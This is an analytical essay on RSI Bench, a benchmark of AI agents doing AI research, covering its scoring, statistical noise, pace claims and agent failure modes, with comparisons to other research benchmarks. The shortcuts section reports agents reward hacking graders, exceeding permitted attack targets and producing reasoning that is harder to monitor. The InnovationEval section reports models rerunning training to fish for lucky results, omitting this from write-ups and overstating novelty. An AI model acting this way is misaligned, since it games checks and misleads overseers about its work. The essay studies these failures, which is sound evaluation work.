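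A benchmark's designers can reduce the problem by choosing a more realistic target. Vals AI sets a target loss for language modelling of 0.6 bits per byte, a unit of prediction error. The top submission, from Claude Fable 5.2, lowered the loss from 1.37 to 0.82. This result would score 71 under RSI Bench's formula with a target of 0.6, but 40 with a target of zero.

Accuracy targets can also be out of reach. In the task about judging web applications, the pair of human graders who agreed most often did so 93.6% of the time. An automatic judge that matched this level would score 87 on a scale running from a baseline of 50% to a target of 100%. To earn the last 13 points, it would have to agree with human graders more often than they agree with each other.

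The score also depends on the unit of measurement. Researchers sometimes report loss as perplexity, which is roughly the number of equally likely words a model is choosing between. Perplexity grows exponentially with loss, and its best possible value is 1. In one *AI4AI-Bench* task, a submission lowered perplexity from 53.4 to 16.2. That closed 71% of the gap to the best possible value when measured in perplexity, but only 30% when measured in loss. Chi and colleagues convert perplexity to loss before scoring so that these tasks are comparable with the others.

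Yi and Gosai name zero loss as one kind of best possible score but do not say which tasks use it. Readers would need to check this for each task before treating a low score as evidence of weak research, especially in pre-training, where loss is the usual measure. The highest pre-training average, 6.2%, would be more than half of what any researcher could achieve if all the tasks resembled the invented one above, but a very poor result if their targets were reachable.

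### Averaging 135 attempts

Each model makes three attempts at each of 45 tasks, or 135 attempts in total. The largest budget for an attempt is 12 H100-hours, so a model can use at most 1,620 H100-hours. Actual use is probably well below that, since some agents stop early and some tasks may have smaller budgets.

The headline score averages a model's three attempts at each task, then averages those results across the 45 tasks. Every task counts equally, so going from 0 to a full solution on one task in all three attempts would raise the score by 2.2 points. A single attempt that scored the floor value instead of 0 would lower it by 0.74 points. The 10 research areas do not count equally, because 45 tasks cannot be divided evenly among them and areas with more tasks have more influence on the score.

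Equally weighted tasks can also have unequal influence on the ranking. A perfect solution scores 10 points above an unchanged baseline on the invented pre-training task, but 100 points above it on a task with a reachable target. Among agents that do no worse than the baseline, the second task can therefore separate models by ten times as many points.

Three attempts give only a rough measure of performance on a single task. In *HarnessOpt-Bench*, which also ran everything three times, the standard error of a setup's average on one set of problems ranged from 1 to 15 points. The headline score is steadier because it averages results from 45 tasks. If each task's average had a standard error of 10 points, and the errors were independent, the headline score's standard error would be about 1.5 points.

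Averaging favors models that do consistently well. Suppose one model scores 30 on all three attempts at a task and another scores 0, 0 and 80. The first has the higher average, 30 against 26.7, but the second has the best single attempt. A laboratory might prefer the second model, since it could run the agent three times and keep the best solution, provided it could reliably tell which was best. One large success may also be worth more than several small ones when an AI system is improving its successor.

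A best-of-three score would hide any failures as long as one attempt went well, and it would partly reward luck, because the highest of three noisy measurements tends to be too high. Chi and colleagues do something similar on a smaller scale by scoring the last three saved copies of each model from a training run and keeping the best result. RSI Bench's average better indicates what to expect from a single attempt, but it probably understates what a laboratory could get by running the same agent many times and selecting carefully.

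## What the models scored and how they failed

GPT-6.2 Astra scored 29.7, the highest of the 13 models, followed by Claude Fable 5.2 with 27.4. Yi and Gosai report that the next three models scored 25 to 26. Grok 4.7 scored lowest, at 4.7, according to 凤凰网科技's summary of the WIRED report.

| Model | Score | Points behind the leader |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-6.2 Astra | 29.7 | 0 |
| Claude Fable 5.2 | 27.4 | 2.3 |
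| Claude Opus 5.5 | 25 to 26 | about 4 |
| Claude Sonnet 5.5 | 25 to 26 | about 4 |
| GPT-6 Astra | 24.9 | 4.8 |
| Seven other models | between 4.7 and 24.9 | 4.8 to 25 |
| Grok 4.7 | 4.7 | 25 |

Two of these figures are less certain than the others. Grok 4.7's score is also 4.7, which may be a coincidence or a copying error somewhere between Scale, WIRED and the Chinese summary. GPT-6 Astra's score is 24.9 in Yi and Gosai's announcement but 23.1 in the summary. Both give the same scores for GPT-6.2 Astra and Claude Fable 5.2, so Scale probably did not rerun the whole benchmark. It may have rerun GPT-6 Astra alone, or someone may have made a mistake. The better figure to use is 24.9, because it comes directly from the people who ran the test.

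Quite different results can produce the same very low average. A model would score about 4.7 if it closed 5% of the gap on nearly every task, or if it closed 15% on 30 tasks and lost 16 points on each of the other 15. In the second case, its average would rise to 10 if it recognised and discarded its harmful changes.

### How firm the ranking is

GPT-6.2 Astra leads Claude Fable 5.2 by 2.3 points, but Yi and Gosai give no error margins in their written results. Scale Labs prints margins on most of its other leaderboards. In October 2026, GPT-6 Astra's score had a margin of 2.5 points on DrugDiscoveryBench, which has 82 tasks from early drug research, and 6.4 points on a test of restructuring code. RSI Bench has only 45 tasks, so margins of a few points would be normal.

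Luck can affect the gap between two models because an agent may do unusually well or badly in a particular attempt, and because the 45 tasks may happen to suit one model better than the other. A task-by-task comparison captures both effects. Each task gives a difference between the two models' average scores. The standard error of the overall gap is the standard deviation of these 45 differences divided by the square root of 45, about 6.7. Researchers usually want a gap of about two standard errors before they call a difference real.

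Yi and Gosai don't report this standard deviation, so the table shows what would follow from several assumed values.

| Assumed standard deviation of the differences | Standard error of the gap | Smallest gap unlikely to be luck |
|---|---|---|
| 8 points | 1.2 | 2.3 |
| 14 points | 2.1 | 4.1 |
| 20 points | 3.0 | 5.8 |
| 30 points | 4.5 | 8.8 |

The lead of 2.3 points would be distinguishable from luck only if the standard deviation of the task-by-task differences between the two models were about 8 points or less. It is probably larger. If each model's three-attempt average on a task had a standard error of 10 points, which is within the range found in *HarnessOpt-Bench*, luck in the attempts would produce a standard deviation of 14 even between two equally good models. Two models with different strengths would differ more from task to task. At a standard deviation of 20, even the 4.8 points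 between first and fifth place could be luck. Tasks with unreachable targets reduce the standard deviation, because they bring all the models' scores closer together.

If the figure for Grok 4.7 is right, the 25-point gap between GPT-6.2 Astra and Grok 4.7 is far too large to be due to chance under any of these assumptions.

The leader's score is also probably slightly too high, since a model that ranks first out of 13 has usually had some luck. Five equally good models, each with a standard error of 1.5 points, would typically be 3.5 points apart from best to worst. The actual top five are 4.8 points apart, which is not much more.

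The harness also affects scores, and more attempts would not remove that effect. On DrugDiscoveryBench, GPT-6 Astra scored 68.7 in a simple harness called mini-SWE-agent and 65.4 in OpenAI's own Codex. That 3.3-point difference is larger than the lead at the top of RSI Bench, where each model ran in only one harness. Effort settings ranged from high to maximum, so some models may have been allowed more thinking than others. GPT-6.2 Astra and Claude Fable 5.2 are both among the strongest models on RSI Bench, but the scores do not establish which is better at AI research.

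### Results by area

Yi and Gosai report that agents "make real progress on infrastructure and post-training, but barely move pre-training". No model averaged more than 6.2 on the pre-training tasks.

GPT-6.2 Astra's average of 6.2 on pre-training tasks still accounts for little of the distance between its overall average of 29.7 and 100. If four of the 45 tasks are about pre-training, it averaged 32 on the other 41. If nine are, it averaged about 36 on the rest. The best agent therefore closed only about a third of the gap even outside its weakest area.

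The top score of 6.2 may overstate that model's ability, because it is the highest of 13 averages over a small number of tasks. If none of the models could really improve on the pre-training baselines, and each average had a standard error of 3 points, the top score would still typically be about 5 by chance.

Pre-training scores could be low for reasons other than weak research. The theoretical best may be far out of reach, as it is when the target is zero loss. The compute budget may also allow fewer experiments. An agent with 12 H100-hours can make four small pre-training runs if each takes three H100-hours, but 36 post-training runs if each takes 20 minutes on one H100. Both people and agents that learn by trial and error would do worse at pre-training for this reason alone.

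Results elsewhere also make it less likely that agents are generally unable to improve AI systems. On the language-modelling task from Vals AI, Claude Fable 5.2's result would score 40 on RSI Bench's scale even with a target of zero. The low scores on RSI Bench may reflect strong baselines and short budgets as well as weak agents. Running the same tasks with five times the computing would help to separate these causes, because a large rise in scores would mean that the budget was the main obstacle.

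Fast feedback probably also helps explain the better results on infrastructure. An agent that rewrites a program to run faster can often measure the effect within minutes, and fairly precisely. An agent that changes a pre-training method may wait hours for a small difference in loss that could be due to chance.

### The claimed pace of improvement

Yi and Gosai write that "capability is moving quickly". They cite the scores of GPT-6 Astra (24.9) and GPT-6.2 Astra (29.7), two models that OpenAI released "within about a month of each other".

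The interval was in fact 75 days. OpenAI released GPT-6 Astra on 3 September 2026 (Forlini, 2026, *OpenAI launches GPT-6 Astra, its most powerful model yet*) and GPT-6.2 Astra on 17 November (Riley, 2026, *OpenAI rolls out GPT-6.2 Astra for professional work*). At first only a limited set of organizations had access to GPT-6 Astra, but OpenAI promised at launch to make it available to paying customers "over the coming days", so counting from that wider release would not shorten the interval to a month.

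The correction makes the apparent pace much slower, whichever score for GPT-6 Astra is right.

| GPT-6 Astra's score | Gain to GPT-6.2 Astra | Gain per 30 days, if 30 days apart | Gain per 30 days, over the real 75 days |
|---|---|---|---|
| 24.9 (Yi and Gosai) | 4.8 | 4.8 | 1.9 |
| 23.1 (凤凰网科技) | 6.6 | 6.6 | 2.6 |

Forecasts based on the two intervals would differ by half a year. At 4.8 points a month, OpenAI's models would reach a score of 50 around the end of March 2027. At 4.8 points every 75 days, they would reach it at the end of September.

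Neither forecast deserves much confidence, because a straight line fits any two points. The true gain could also plausibly be anywhere from 0.6 to 9 points if each model's overall score has a standard error of 1.5 points. At those rates, the models would need between about six months and more than six years to reach a score of 50.

On other tests, the gain from one model release was sometimes a poor guide to the gain from the next. OpenAI's launch announcement, *GPT-6 Astra*, reports that the model scored 64.6% on Terminal-Bench Science, a test of scientific work at the command line, up 42 points from GPT-5.6 Sol's 22.4%. GPT-6.2 Astra then added only 9 points, according to Newsroom America's *OpenAI Launches GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol, Claiming Frontier Performance at Lower Cost* (2026). On Agents' Last Exam, a test of professional work with many steps, the same two releases brought similar gains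 of 5.7 and 5.2 points.

GPT-6.2 Astra closed 25% of the gap between GPT-6 Astra's score and 100 on Terminal-Bench Science, 13% on Agents' Last Exam and 6% on RSI Bench. The RSI Bench figure may be lower partly because 100 is out of reach on some of its tasks. The comparison gives no sign that OpenAI's models are improving faster at AI research than at other work.

None of these scores would fully reflect the progress between the two models. GPT-6.2 Astra scored higher than GPT-6 Astra on both OpenAI tests at less than a third of the cost. A laboratory with a fixed budget could therefore run three times as many attempts and keep the best, but RSI Bench gives each model three attempts regardless of cost.

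The simplest improvement would be to add scores for older models from the same company. Running GPT-5.5 and GPT-5.6 Sol on the same 45 tasks would give four data points covering most of 2026, and readers could see whether gains were speeding up, slowing down or irregular.

### Stopping early

Yi and Gosai call the agents' failures "behavioral as much as technical" and name three: stopping early, testing the wrong ideas and taking shortcuts. They give no counts, so it is unclear how many of the 1,755 attempts each failure affected, or whether strong and weak models failed in the same ways.

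An early stop would be easy to find in a trajectory because the agent submits with much of its budget unused, perhaps right after its first success or after several failures in a row. It gets no credit for unused time. Suppose each experiment takes half an hour on one processor and has a 10% chance of finding a worthwhile improvement. An agent that stops after six experiments has a 47% chance of finding at least one such improvement, compared with 92% if it uses all 12 hours to run 24 experiments.

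Stopping with time left can still be sensible. The agent may have good reason to think that the remaining ideas all need a lot of compute, and further testing on the same visible data makes it more likely to keep a version that scored well by chance. Scale could find out which agents stopped too early by restarting some of them where they left off, with their unused budget, and measuring how much they improved.

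According to 凤凰网科技, Yi's explanation is that models seem to lack something that drives human researchers through one round of work after another. Yi said it could be stubbornness, obsessiveness or a refusal to settle for the result they have.

According to the same account, Gosai thinks models are now good at tasks with clear goals, even ones that take hours or days, but tend to give up on open research problems. The length of the work is therefore not the main difficulty. When a program fails a test, the error message often shows what to fix, but a training experiment may fail because the idea is bad, the code contains a mistake, or the model needed longer to train. If an agent can't tell which of these happened, it has no obvious next step.

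*AI4AI-Bench* offers evidence that persistence depends partly on the effort setting. Chi and colleagues found that agents measured their work far more often at high effort than at low, and that whether they even tried to improve the training algorithms depended heavily on the setting. The agents sometimes succeeded, but not reliably. Scale used high to maximum effort, so low effort cannot explain why agents stopped early on RSI Bench, but the result still counts against the idea that a model's persistence is fixed.

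The harness can also keep an agent working longer, either by starting another round whenever the agent reports that it has finished or by refusing a submission until the agent has used most of its time.

Poor memory may also cause agents to stop early. In a long session, an agent's notes and results eventually exceed the text the model can take in at once, so the harness replaces older material with a summary. OpenAI warns that each summary can leave out details about why a fix failed. An agent that has lost those details may repeat failed experiments or conclude that it has tried everything. With GPT-6 Astra, OpenAI introduced an experimental, opt-in feature in Codex that lets the model keep notes throughout a session and search its earlier work. Yi and Gosai do not say whether any of their harnesses had such a feature. If poor memory caused many of the early stops, better software could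 prevent them without changing the models.

### Testing the wrong ideas

This failure is harder to recognise because a reviewer has to know what a better idea would have been, but some signs are fairly clear. An agent may adjust the same setting 10 times even though its own results show the setting hardly matters. It may change four things at once, so nobody can tell which one helped. It may drop a good idea after one unlucky run, or base all its later work on one lucky run.

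Other cases are clear only in hindsight. Suppose a model does badly at maths because a third of its training examples contain wrong answers. Reading the examples for 10 minutes might reveal the problem, but an agent that instead spends 12 hours adjusting the training program will gain little, however carefully it works.

Agents in other studies also preferred small, familiar changes. 虎嗅网 reports that most agents in *AI4AI-Bench* did not change the core learning algorithm, although improving it was the purpose of the test. The coding agents in *VeRO* similarly tended to edit instructions.

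Cautious changes may have been a reasonable choice, though, because many attempts in *AI4AI-Bench* finished below the original algorithm. Suppose, using invented numbers, that adjusting settings reliably gains 5 points, while a new algorithm gains 60 points one time in 10 and loses 10 points otherwise. An agent that always submits the new algorithm would lose 3 points on average. If it notices when the algorithm has failed and has time to adjust settings instead, it would gain 10.5 points on average. Ambitious research is therefore worthwhile only if an agent can judge its results and has enough budget left to recover from a failure. The budgets of both benchmarks may often be too small for that.

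According to 凤凰网科技, Gosai blamed a lack of creativity, saying that models don't seem to draw inspiration from other disciplines or come up with novel approaches the way human researchers often do.

GPT-6 Astra closed about a quarter of the gap on RSI Bench, but its work in mathematics makes a general lack of creativity hard to believe. For more than a decade, the best result on small gaps between primes was that infinitely many pairs of primes lie at most 246 apart. The mathematician Julia Stadlmann recently lowered the figure to 240, and GPT-6 Astra then helped to lower it to 186. The model also improved part of a bound on unusually large gaps between primes that had stood for more than 80 years.

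Mathematics and AI research differ in how a researcher finds out whether an idea works. A mathematician or a model can check a step in a proof by reasoning, and can discard hundreds of bad ideas with very little effort. In AI research, people often can't predict what a change will do, so they have to train a model to find out. When they can run only a few dozen experiments, choosing which idea to test matters more than having many ideas. The weakness, at least for the strongest models, may therefore be in judging which ideas to test.

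Researchers who have studied such failures disagree about the cause. R&D World describes a study in which AI agents had to write research papers. One model relied heavily on a single sample and replaced one rule of thumb with another without fixing the underlying faults. The researchers were unsure whether the cause was "a lack of creativity, poor judgment, or epistemic lock-in". Epistemic lock-in means keeping an early belief despite later evidence against it.

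The study has several weaknesses. The sample was small. The reviewers had worked on the same questions for months and knew that machines had written the papers, which may have made them harsher. The agents had to produce a paper even if they found nothing worth reporting. The team also disclosed that core members were publicly known for the view that recursive self-improvement is unlikely to arrive soon.

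An experiment on RSI Bench tasks could separate the three explanations. Human experts would give the agent a list of 10 ideas for a task, including two known to work well. An agent that lacked only creativity would choose well from the list and score higher, while one with poor judgment would test the wrong ideas. To test for lock-in, the experimenters would start the agent on a bad idea, show it clear evidence against that idea, and count how many more experiments it spent on the idea.

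### Reaching for shortcuts

Shortcuts range from mild to serious. An agent may choose whatever raises the validation score without checking whether it will work on other data. It may tailor its solution to particular problems it can see. At the serious end, it may reward hack by breaking the rules, for example by submitting a model it was not allowed to use or by interfering with the grader.

A reviewer reading a trajectory would look for actions with no research purpose, such as searching the sandbox for answer files, studying the grader's code for weak points, or adding a special case for one visible problem. The agent's written summary may also omit a step that appears in the trajectory. Milder shortcuts are harder to judge, because a researcher may have good reasons to read the grader's code or look closely at a single problem.

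Shortcuts can raise or lower an agent's score. If an agent fits its solution to the visible problems, the gain disappears on the hidden test and the agent has wasted its time. If the grader notices a forbidden method and rejects the submission, the agent scores 0. If nobody notices, the score rises and overstates the agent's research ability.

Scale runs its anti-cheat trials and trajectory review before a task enters the benchmark. Yi and Gosai do not say whether a model or a person also read the 1,755 attempts behind the published scores. If neither did, some of the 29.7% could come from shortcuts that the graders missed.

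Gosai connects shortcuts with difficulty, saying that models take them or give up when a problem is open and has no clear answer, according to 凤凰网科技. OpenAI found something similar when it gave models difficult or impossible hacking tasks in which they could go beyond the target they had permission to attack. GPT-5.6 Sol, running without the safeguards that customers get, went beyond its permitted target 48% of the time. RSI Bench may provoke shortcuts for the same reason, since its reviewers reject tasks that leading models find easy.

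Whether stronger models take more shortcuts is disputed. *The State of Recursive Self-Improvement* argues that they take more shortcuts and cleverer ones, and that the research papers agree. It adds that new releases of Terminal-Bench now consist largely of changes that make tasks harder to cheat on. If stronger models do cheat more, and more cleverly, the anti-cheat trials will have to be repeated with every new generation, because next year's agents may be able to fool a grader that today's cannot.

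OpenAI found the opposite, at least for one kind of behavior. On the test where GPT-5.6 Sol exceeded its permission 48% of the time, the stronger GPT-6 Astra never did. GPT-6 Astra also never tried to get around an automatic reviewer that had refused it permission to act, even when OpenAI made the reviewer easy to evade and the task impossible to finish otherwise. OpenAI was testing its own product, and it built the first test in response to an earlier incident. A model that respects an explicit limit on what it may attack might still exploit a loosely worded rule in a research task. But the results show that more capable models don't necessarily take more shortcuts, if the developer trains against them.

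Even so, detection may be getting harder. In tests that asked the models to evade monitoring, OpenAI found GPT-6 Astra's written reasoning harder to monitor than GPT-5.6 Sol's. OpenAI says this is because Astra has more control over what it writes on simpler tasks and needs fewer written steps to solve a problem. Reviewers who read a trajectory depend partly on that reasoning to tell an honest mistake from a deliberate trick. When there is less of it, they have to rely more on the agent's actions and the hidden test.

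AIDE²'s developers used hidden tests while the system was improving itself, and 虎嗅网 reports that reward hacking became less common but did not stop.

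## How other tests measure AI research ability

GPT-6.2 Astra's score of 29.7 would be easier to judge if RSI Bench included scores for human researchers or published methods on the same tasks. Other groups have built tests that include such comparisons. Some also give agents far more computing power than RSI Bench does, or check whether agents can make genuine discoveries.

### Comparing agents with people

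METR built RE-Bench in 2024 to compare agents directly with human experts. In *RE-Bench*, by Wijk, Lin and colleagues, 61 machine-learning experts made 71 eight-hour attempts at seven research tasks. Agents worked under the same conditions, with a starting solution, a machine with one to six H100 processors, and a way to score their progress. One task was to speed up a program that runs on a graphics processor, and another was to build a harness that helps a model solve programming problems.

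If agents do much worse than experts who have the same resources, they probably cannot take over the experts' work. Equal scores would be weaker evidence that they can, because the tasks are smaller than most real research projects and have clearer goals and faster feedback.

The experts scored above zero in 82% of their attempts and matched or beat METR's strong reference solutions in 24%. The reference solutions were therefore hard to match, but a good researcher could sometimes do it in a working day.

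In METR's test, whether people or agents did better depended on the time allowed. With two hours per task, the best agents scored four times as high as the experts. With eight hours, the experts were narrowly ahead. With 32 hours in total, split across several attempts of which only the best counted, the experts scored twice as high as the best agent. Agents could write and test solutions more than 10 times as fast as people, which is a large advantage when time is short, but people made better use of extra hours. RSI Bench sets a single budget for each task, so a human score would show who was ahead at that budget but might mislead readers about longer projects.

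Most of the agents' solutions scored close to zero, but a few were excellent. OpenAI's o1-preview and Anthropic's Claude 3.5 Sonnet each wrote a faster graphics-processor program than any of the nine experts who tried that task. METR counted only the best of several attempts, which favors agents whose results vary this much.

Later models have nearly exhausted RE-Bench. Stanford AIMS Lab's *RE-Bench* page gives success rates for 37 models, calculated from METR's own logs.

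| Model | Success rate on RE-Bench tasks |
|---|---|
| o1-preview | 1% |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet (newer version) | 9% |
| GPT-5 | 38% |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 62% |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 97% |

These rates are based on pass-or-fail scoring, so they are not comparable with the graded scores from 2024. But the 9% and 97% figures both use this method, so the scoring does not explain the rise between them. Claude Opus 4.6 is several releases older than Claude Opus 5.5, which took part in RSI Bench. If the older model already succeeds almost every time, the test can no longer rank the best current models.

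METR has since moved to harder tasks. Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues (2026) say in their title that the model abilities relevant to AI research are "improving rapidly", and that measuring them is becoming more difficult. Their update includes tasks that would take people far longer than the earlier ones, according to *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (Newsroom America, 2026). Comparing AI with people on longer tasks is expensive, because one attempt at a month-long task takes an expert a month and a fair comparison needs several experts.

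Scale has published no human result for RSI Bench. Yi's comparison of models with human researchers, as 凤凰网科技 reports it, is about persistence and includes no scores. The tasks are short enough to make a human comparison practical. One expert spending 12 hours on each of the 45 tasks would need 540 hours, slightly less than the 568 hours that METR allowed its experts. The result could change what the top score means, because GPT-6.2 Astra would be well ahead of experts who averaged 15 but far behind experts who averaged 70.

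### Using existing results as a yardstick

Vals AI uses existing results to avoid the cost of new human attempts. On each of the four tasks in its RSI Index, the baseline scores 0, a chosen reference result scores 0.5 and the theoretical best scores 1, with a logarithmic scale in between.

| Task | Budget | Baseline | Reference | Theoretical best | Best result so far |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Compress 100 MB of Wikipedia | 24 hours, one H100 | 2.92 bits per byte | 1.2435 (NNCP, an existing compressor) | 0.6 | 1.2505 (Claude Fable 5.2) |
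| Train a small language model | 24 hours, one H100 | 1.37 bits per byte | 0.85 (research from 2019) | 0.6 | 0.82 (Claude Fable 5.2) |
| Improve an automatic judge | 12 hours, no graphics processors | 50% | 93.6% (agreement between two people) | 99% | 81.5% (GPT-6 Sol) |
| Post-train a model to answer finance questions | 30 hours, 16 RTX PRO 6000 processors | 35.4% | 59.4% (Muse Spark 1.2, a Meta model) | 99% | 44.5% (Claude Opus 5.5) |

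Compression is relevant to AI research because it depends on prediction, which is also what a language model learns in pre-training. Better predictions make smaller files. A compressor needs one bit to record a byte of text if it gave that byte a probability of one half, but eight bits if it gave all 256 possible bytes equal probability. The compressed file must reproduce the original exactly, and Vals AI counts the decompression program as part of the file's size, so an agent can't hide the text inside the program.

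At 2.92 bits per byte, the baseline shrinks the 100 MB to 36.5 MB. The reference shrinks it to 15.5 MB, and the theoretical best would shrink it to 7.5 MB. Matching the reference closes about 72% of the gap:

100 × (2.92 − 1.2435) ÷ (2.92 − 0.6) = 100 × 1.6765 ÷ 2.32 ≈ 72

A result equal to the reference, a specialised compressor, would score 72 on RSI Bench's scale and 0.5 on Vals AI's. Claude Fable 5.2 came within 0.6% of the reference, so its scores are almost exactly the same. Nobody may know how to close much of the remaining gap, but someone who saw only the 72, without the reference for comparison, might think that more than a quarter of the work remained.

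Matching the reference closes 68% of the gap on training a language model, 89% on the judge task and 38% on post-training. A result that closes 38% of the gap therefore matches the reference on post-training but falls far short of it on the judge task.

Vals AI also warns that its references do not consistently represent the best human performance. The reference for training a language model is a 2019 result that took 175 hours on one of Google's AI processors. Three models have beaten it with programs that train for 30 minutes on one H100, but the agents had a newer processor and could draw on seven more years of published research. The strongest submissions mainly combined and tuned established techniques, so beating the 2019 result does not show that agents can do better research than people can today.

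The logarithmic scale gives odd results near the baseline. On the post-training task, GPT-6 Astra raised accuracy by 0.08 percentage points, from 35.38% to 35.46%, and scored 0.08. One more correct answer among the 126 test questions would raise accuracy by about 0.8 points, so the gain could easily be luck. On the judge task, the same model raised agreement with human graders by 17.8 points and scored only 0.10.

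Claude Fable 5.2 has the highest average score, 0.38, followed by Claude Opus 5.5 with 0.37. Vals AI ran each model only once per task, so this difference is too small to mean much. GPT-6.2 Astra, the leader on RSI Bench, is not on Vals AI's list.

Agents look strong in opposite areas on the two benchmarks. On RSI Bench, they did worst at pre-training and made real progress on post-training. On Vals AI's task of training a language model from scratch, all 27 models beat the baseline, but only seven did so on its post-training task. The different starting points probably explain much of the contrast. Vals AI's pre-training baseline is a simple starter program, while its post-training task begins with a capable Qwen model that its developer had already trained to use tools. Agents may therefore look weak in a research area only because the baseline there is good.

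Vals AI's records also suggest that choosing what to test matters more than running many tests. On language-model training, GPT-5.6 Sol recorded 114 trials and finished behind most models, while Claude Fable 5.1 recorded 47 and came within half a percent of the reference. On post-training, Claude Opus 5 found that the model it was improving left out a required piece of information in about 84% of its early document searches. Claude Opus 5 wrote training examples aimed at that fault, and the model's accuracy rose from 35.4% to 42.2%.

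Vals AI runs agents on the Vals RSI Index in a loop until the time is used up, so stopping early hurts their scores less than it does on RSI Bench. Kimi K3 sometimes treated a project as finished and then found improvements when it resumed. This is direct evidence that stopping early can lower an agent's score, and that the agent's harness can recover some of the lost points.

### Paying for larger experiments

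The sample tasks for the OpenRSI Foundation's index need between 5,815 and 20,864 H100-hours per run, while RSI Bench allows at most 12 per attempt. If renting an H100 costs $2 an hour, a run of the largest OpenRSI task costs about $42,000 in computing, compared with at most $24 for an attempt at an RSI Bench task. The foundation is still looking for sponsors to provide computing and has not yet published any agent scores.

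In its pre-training task, an agent has to design a better optimizer, the rule that a training program uses to turn measured errors into changes in the model's weights. The agent starts from an existing human recipe and is scored on how much it improves that recipe. The task covers six model sizes, from 550 million to 2.5 billion weights. Training the smallest model once takes 17.6 H100-hours, more than RSI Bench allows for a whole attempt, and training the largest takes 2,932.

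Testing at several sizes is useful because the method that does best in a small experiment may not do best in a larger one. In the invented example below, optimizer B does worse than optimizer A at small scale, but its loss falls slightly faster as compute increases.

| Computing used | Loss with A | Loss with B | Better optimizer |
|---|---|---|---|
| 12 H100-hours | 3.00 | 3.05 | A |
| 120 H100-hours | 2.90 | 2.93 | A |
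| 1,200 H100-hours | 2.80 | 2.81 | A |
| 12,000 H100-hours | 2.70 | 2.69 | B |

An agent with only 12 H100-hours would reject B. An agent that could test the first three sizes would see B's disadvantage shrink by 0.02 at each step and could predict that B would win at the fourth size. It would need precise measurements, though, because random differences of 0.02 between training runs would hide the trend.

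The opposite mistake is also possible. A trick may help a small model learn a pattern that a large model would have learned without it, so the benefit disappears at full size. RSI Bench can't detect either mistake because it never tests an agent's method at a much larger scale.

Nobody knows how much of AI progress depends on methods of this kind. *Updates from METR report* (Davidson, 2026) considers what would happen if AI did all the research but had no more computing power than before. If many new algorithms become useful only at larger scales, progress could be much slower than the amount of research suggests. Davidson also gives a reason to doubt such a slowdown, which is that METR's report on Anthropic predicted no bottlenecks.

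Induction Labs tested the effect of larger budgets directly with FrontierML, a benchmark it published in October 2026. It has 21 tasks in six areas, including language-model training, computer use, and vision and audio. An agent gets 12 hours in a sandbox without a graphics processor, plus $10, $50 or $200 to spend on computing and data. It decides what to buy and can build on an existing model or train a new one. Clark (2026), in *Import AI 481*, describes a task about generating screenshots. The best agent retrained an image-generating model, while other successful agents had a language model write a program that drew the picture.

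Claude Opus 5.5 scored 45.4 with the smallest budget, $10, 52.4 with $50 and 58.8 with $200, according to EconoTimes' *Larger Budgets Lift Scores for Some AI Models* (2026). That is a gain of about 3 points for each doubling of the budget, with no sign of levelling off. Kimi K3.1 Pro rose only from 25.5 with $10 to 29.6 with $200, about 1 point per doubling. The gap between the two models therefore grew from 20 points to 29.

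If RSI Bench tasks behave similarly, the limit of 12 H100-hours lowers the strongest agents' scores most. Larger budgets would then raise the top scores and widen the gap between strong and weak models. The size of these effects could be quite different, since FrontierML agents can also buy data, while RSI Bench agents work with the data they receive.

### Leaving the measure of success open

RSI Bench gives agents a measure of progress, but researchers often have to invent their own. A second benchmark called FrontierML, from the startup Synthetic Sciences, requires agents to do the same. Agents have 12 hours and H100 processors to work on 25 open research problems. They can't see the grading criteria, so they must develop their own measures and decide how far to trust them. Radar Digital's *FrontierML* (2026) reports that none of the five models tested reached the high-performance level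 on any problem. Claude Fable 5.2 did best, with an average score of 0.523. This score is unrelated to those on Induction Labs' benchmark, which is also called FrontierML.

METR's November update also includes work that a program cannot grade. In one task, models had to design new tests of AI systems, and METR's staff considered none of them useful. In another, models scored philosophical arguments and did worse than people, as Newsroom America reports. *Can AI agents conduct open-ended AI research?* describes a similar approach called shadow evaluations, in which an agent works on the central question of a good unpublished paper and the paper's authors grade the result.

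Human grading lets a test cover more of what researchers do, but it is slow and graders can disagree. The shadow evaluations covered only two papers. RSI Bench has 45 tasks and 1,755 graded attempts, and having experts spend several hours grading each attempt would have been hard to manage.

### Looking for real innovations

An agent can do well on many of these tasks by applying known techniques skilfully. Epoch AI, a research organisation that tracks AI progress, built InnovationEval to test whether an agent can discover something comparable to a recent human innovation. *Can AI automate AI R&D yet?* (Owen and Bye, October 2026) reported the first results and concluded "not yet".

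The test needs a human discovery that the models have never seen. Epoch AI chose Self-Distillation Policy Optimization (SDPO), a post-training technique in which a model teaches itself from its earlier mistakes. The SDPO paper was too recent to be in the training data of Claude Fable 5 or GPT-5.6 Sol. Each model got a strong existing method as a baseline and 3,000 hours on graphics processors, but had no internet access. It had to come up with a new post-training technique, implement it, run the experiments and interpret them. The researchers then compared its improvement over the baseline with SDPO's.

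Claude Fable 5's technique did not improve performance. GPT-5.6 Sol achieved 35% of SDPO's gain on a generous reading, but its method made training much slower. The figure fell to 15% when the researchers compared scores after similar training times and excluded gains from outside the permitted approach. Even this small improvement seems to have come from copying earlier methods.

These agents had 250 times as many processor-hours as RSI Bench allows, so a small budget cannot be the only reason agents struggle with open research problems. They may still have needed more, because a human team might use more than 3,000 processor-hours on failed experiments before finding a technique worth publishing.

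Both models also reported inflated results. When they could not make progress, they repeated nearly identical training runs, so that random variation would sometimes make a useless method look better. Claude Fable 5 wrote in its working notes that its reruns were "purely to fish for better checkpoints" (saved copies of the model). It mentioned them only in passing in its final write-up, and GPT-5.6 Sol did not mention its own at all. Both write-ups also overstated how novel the methods were.

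A hidden test would not fully solve this problem, because a model that is slightly better through luck in training will also do slightly better on hidden data. Someone has to read the record or repeat the training to find out whether the method caused the improvement.

Epoch AI also tested newer models whose training data probably included the SDPO paper. GPT-6 Astra got the best score by partly rebuilding SDPO, apparently from memory, without acknowledging it. Claude Fable 5.1 tried to implement SDPO but gave up after several failed experiments. Neither model matched the original result. Both had trouble making the method work even though they already had the main idea, so a lack of creativity cannot explain why they fell short.

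Owen and Bye present these results as early evidence. The comparison uses only one paper in one research area, and only two models attempted it without prior knowledge. Each paper is also useful for only a short time, because later models will have been trained on it. Epoch AI therefore has to find a new discovery for each round, and the new one may be easier or harder to match.

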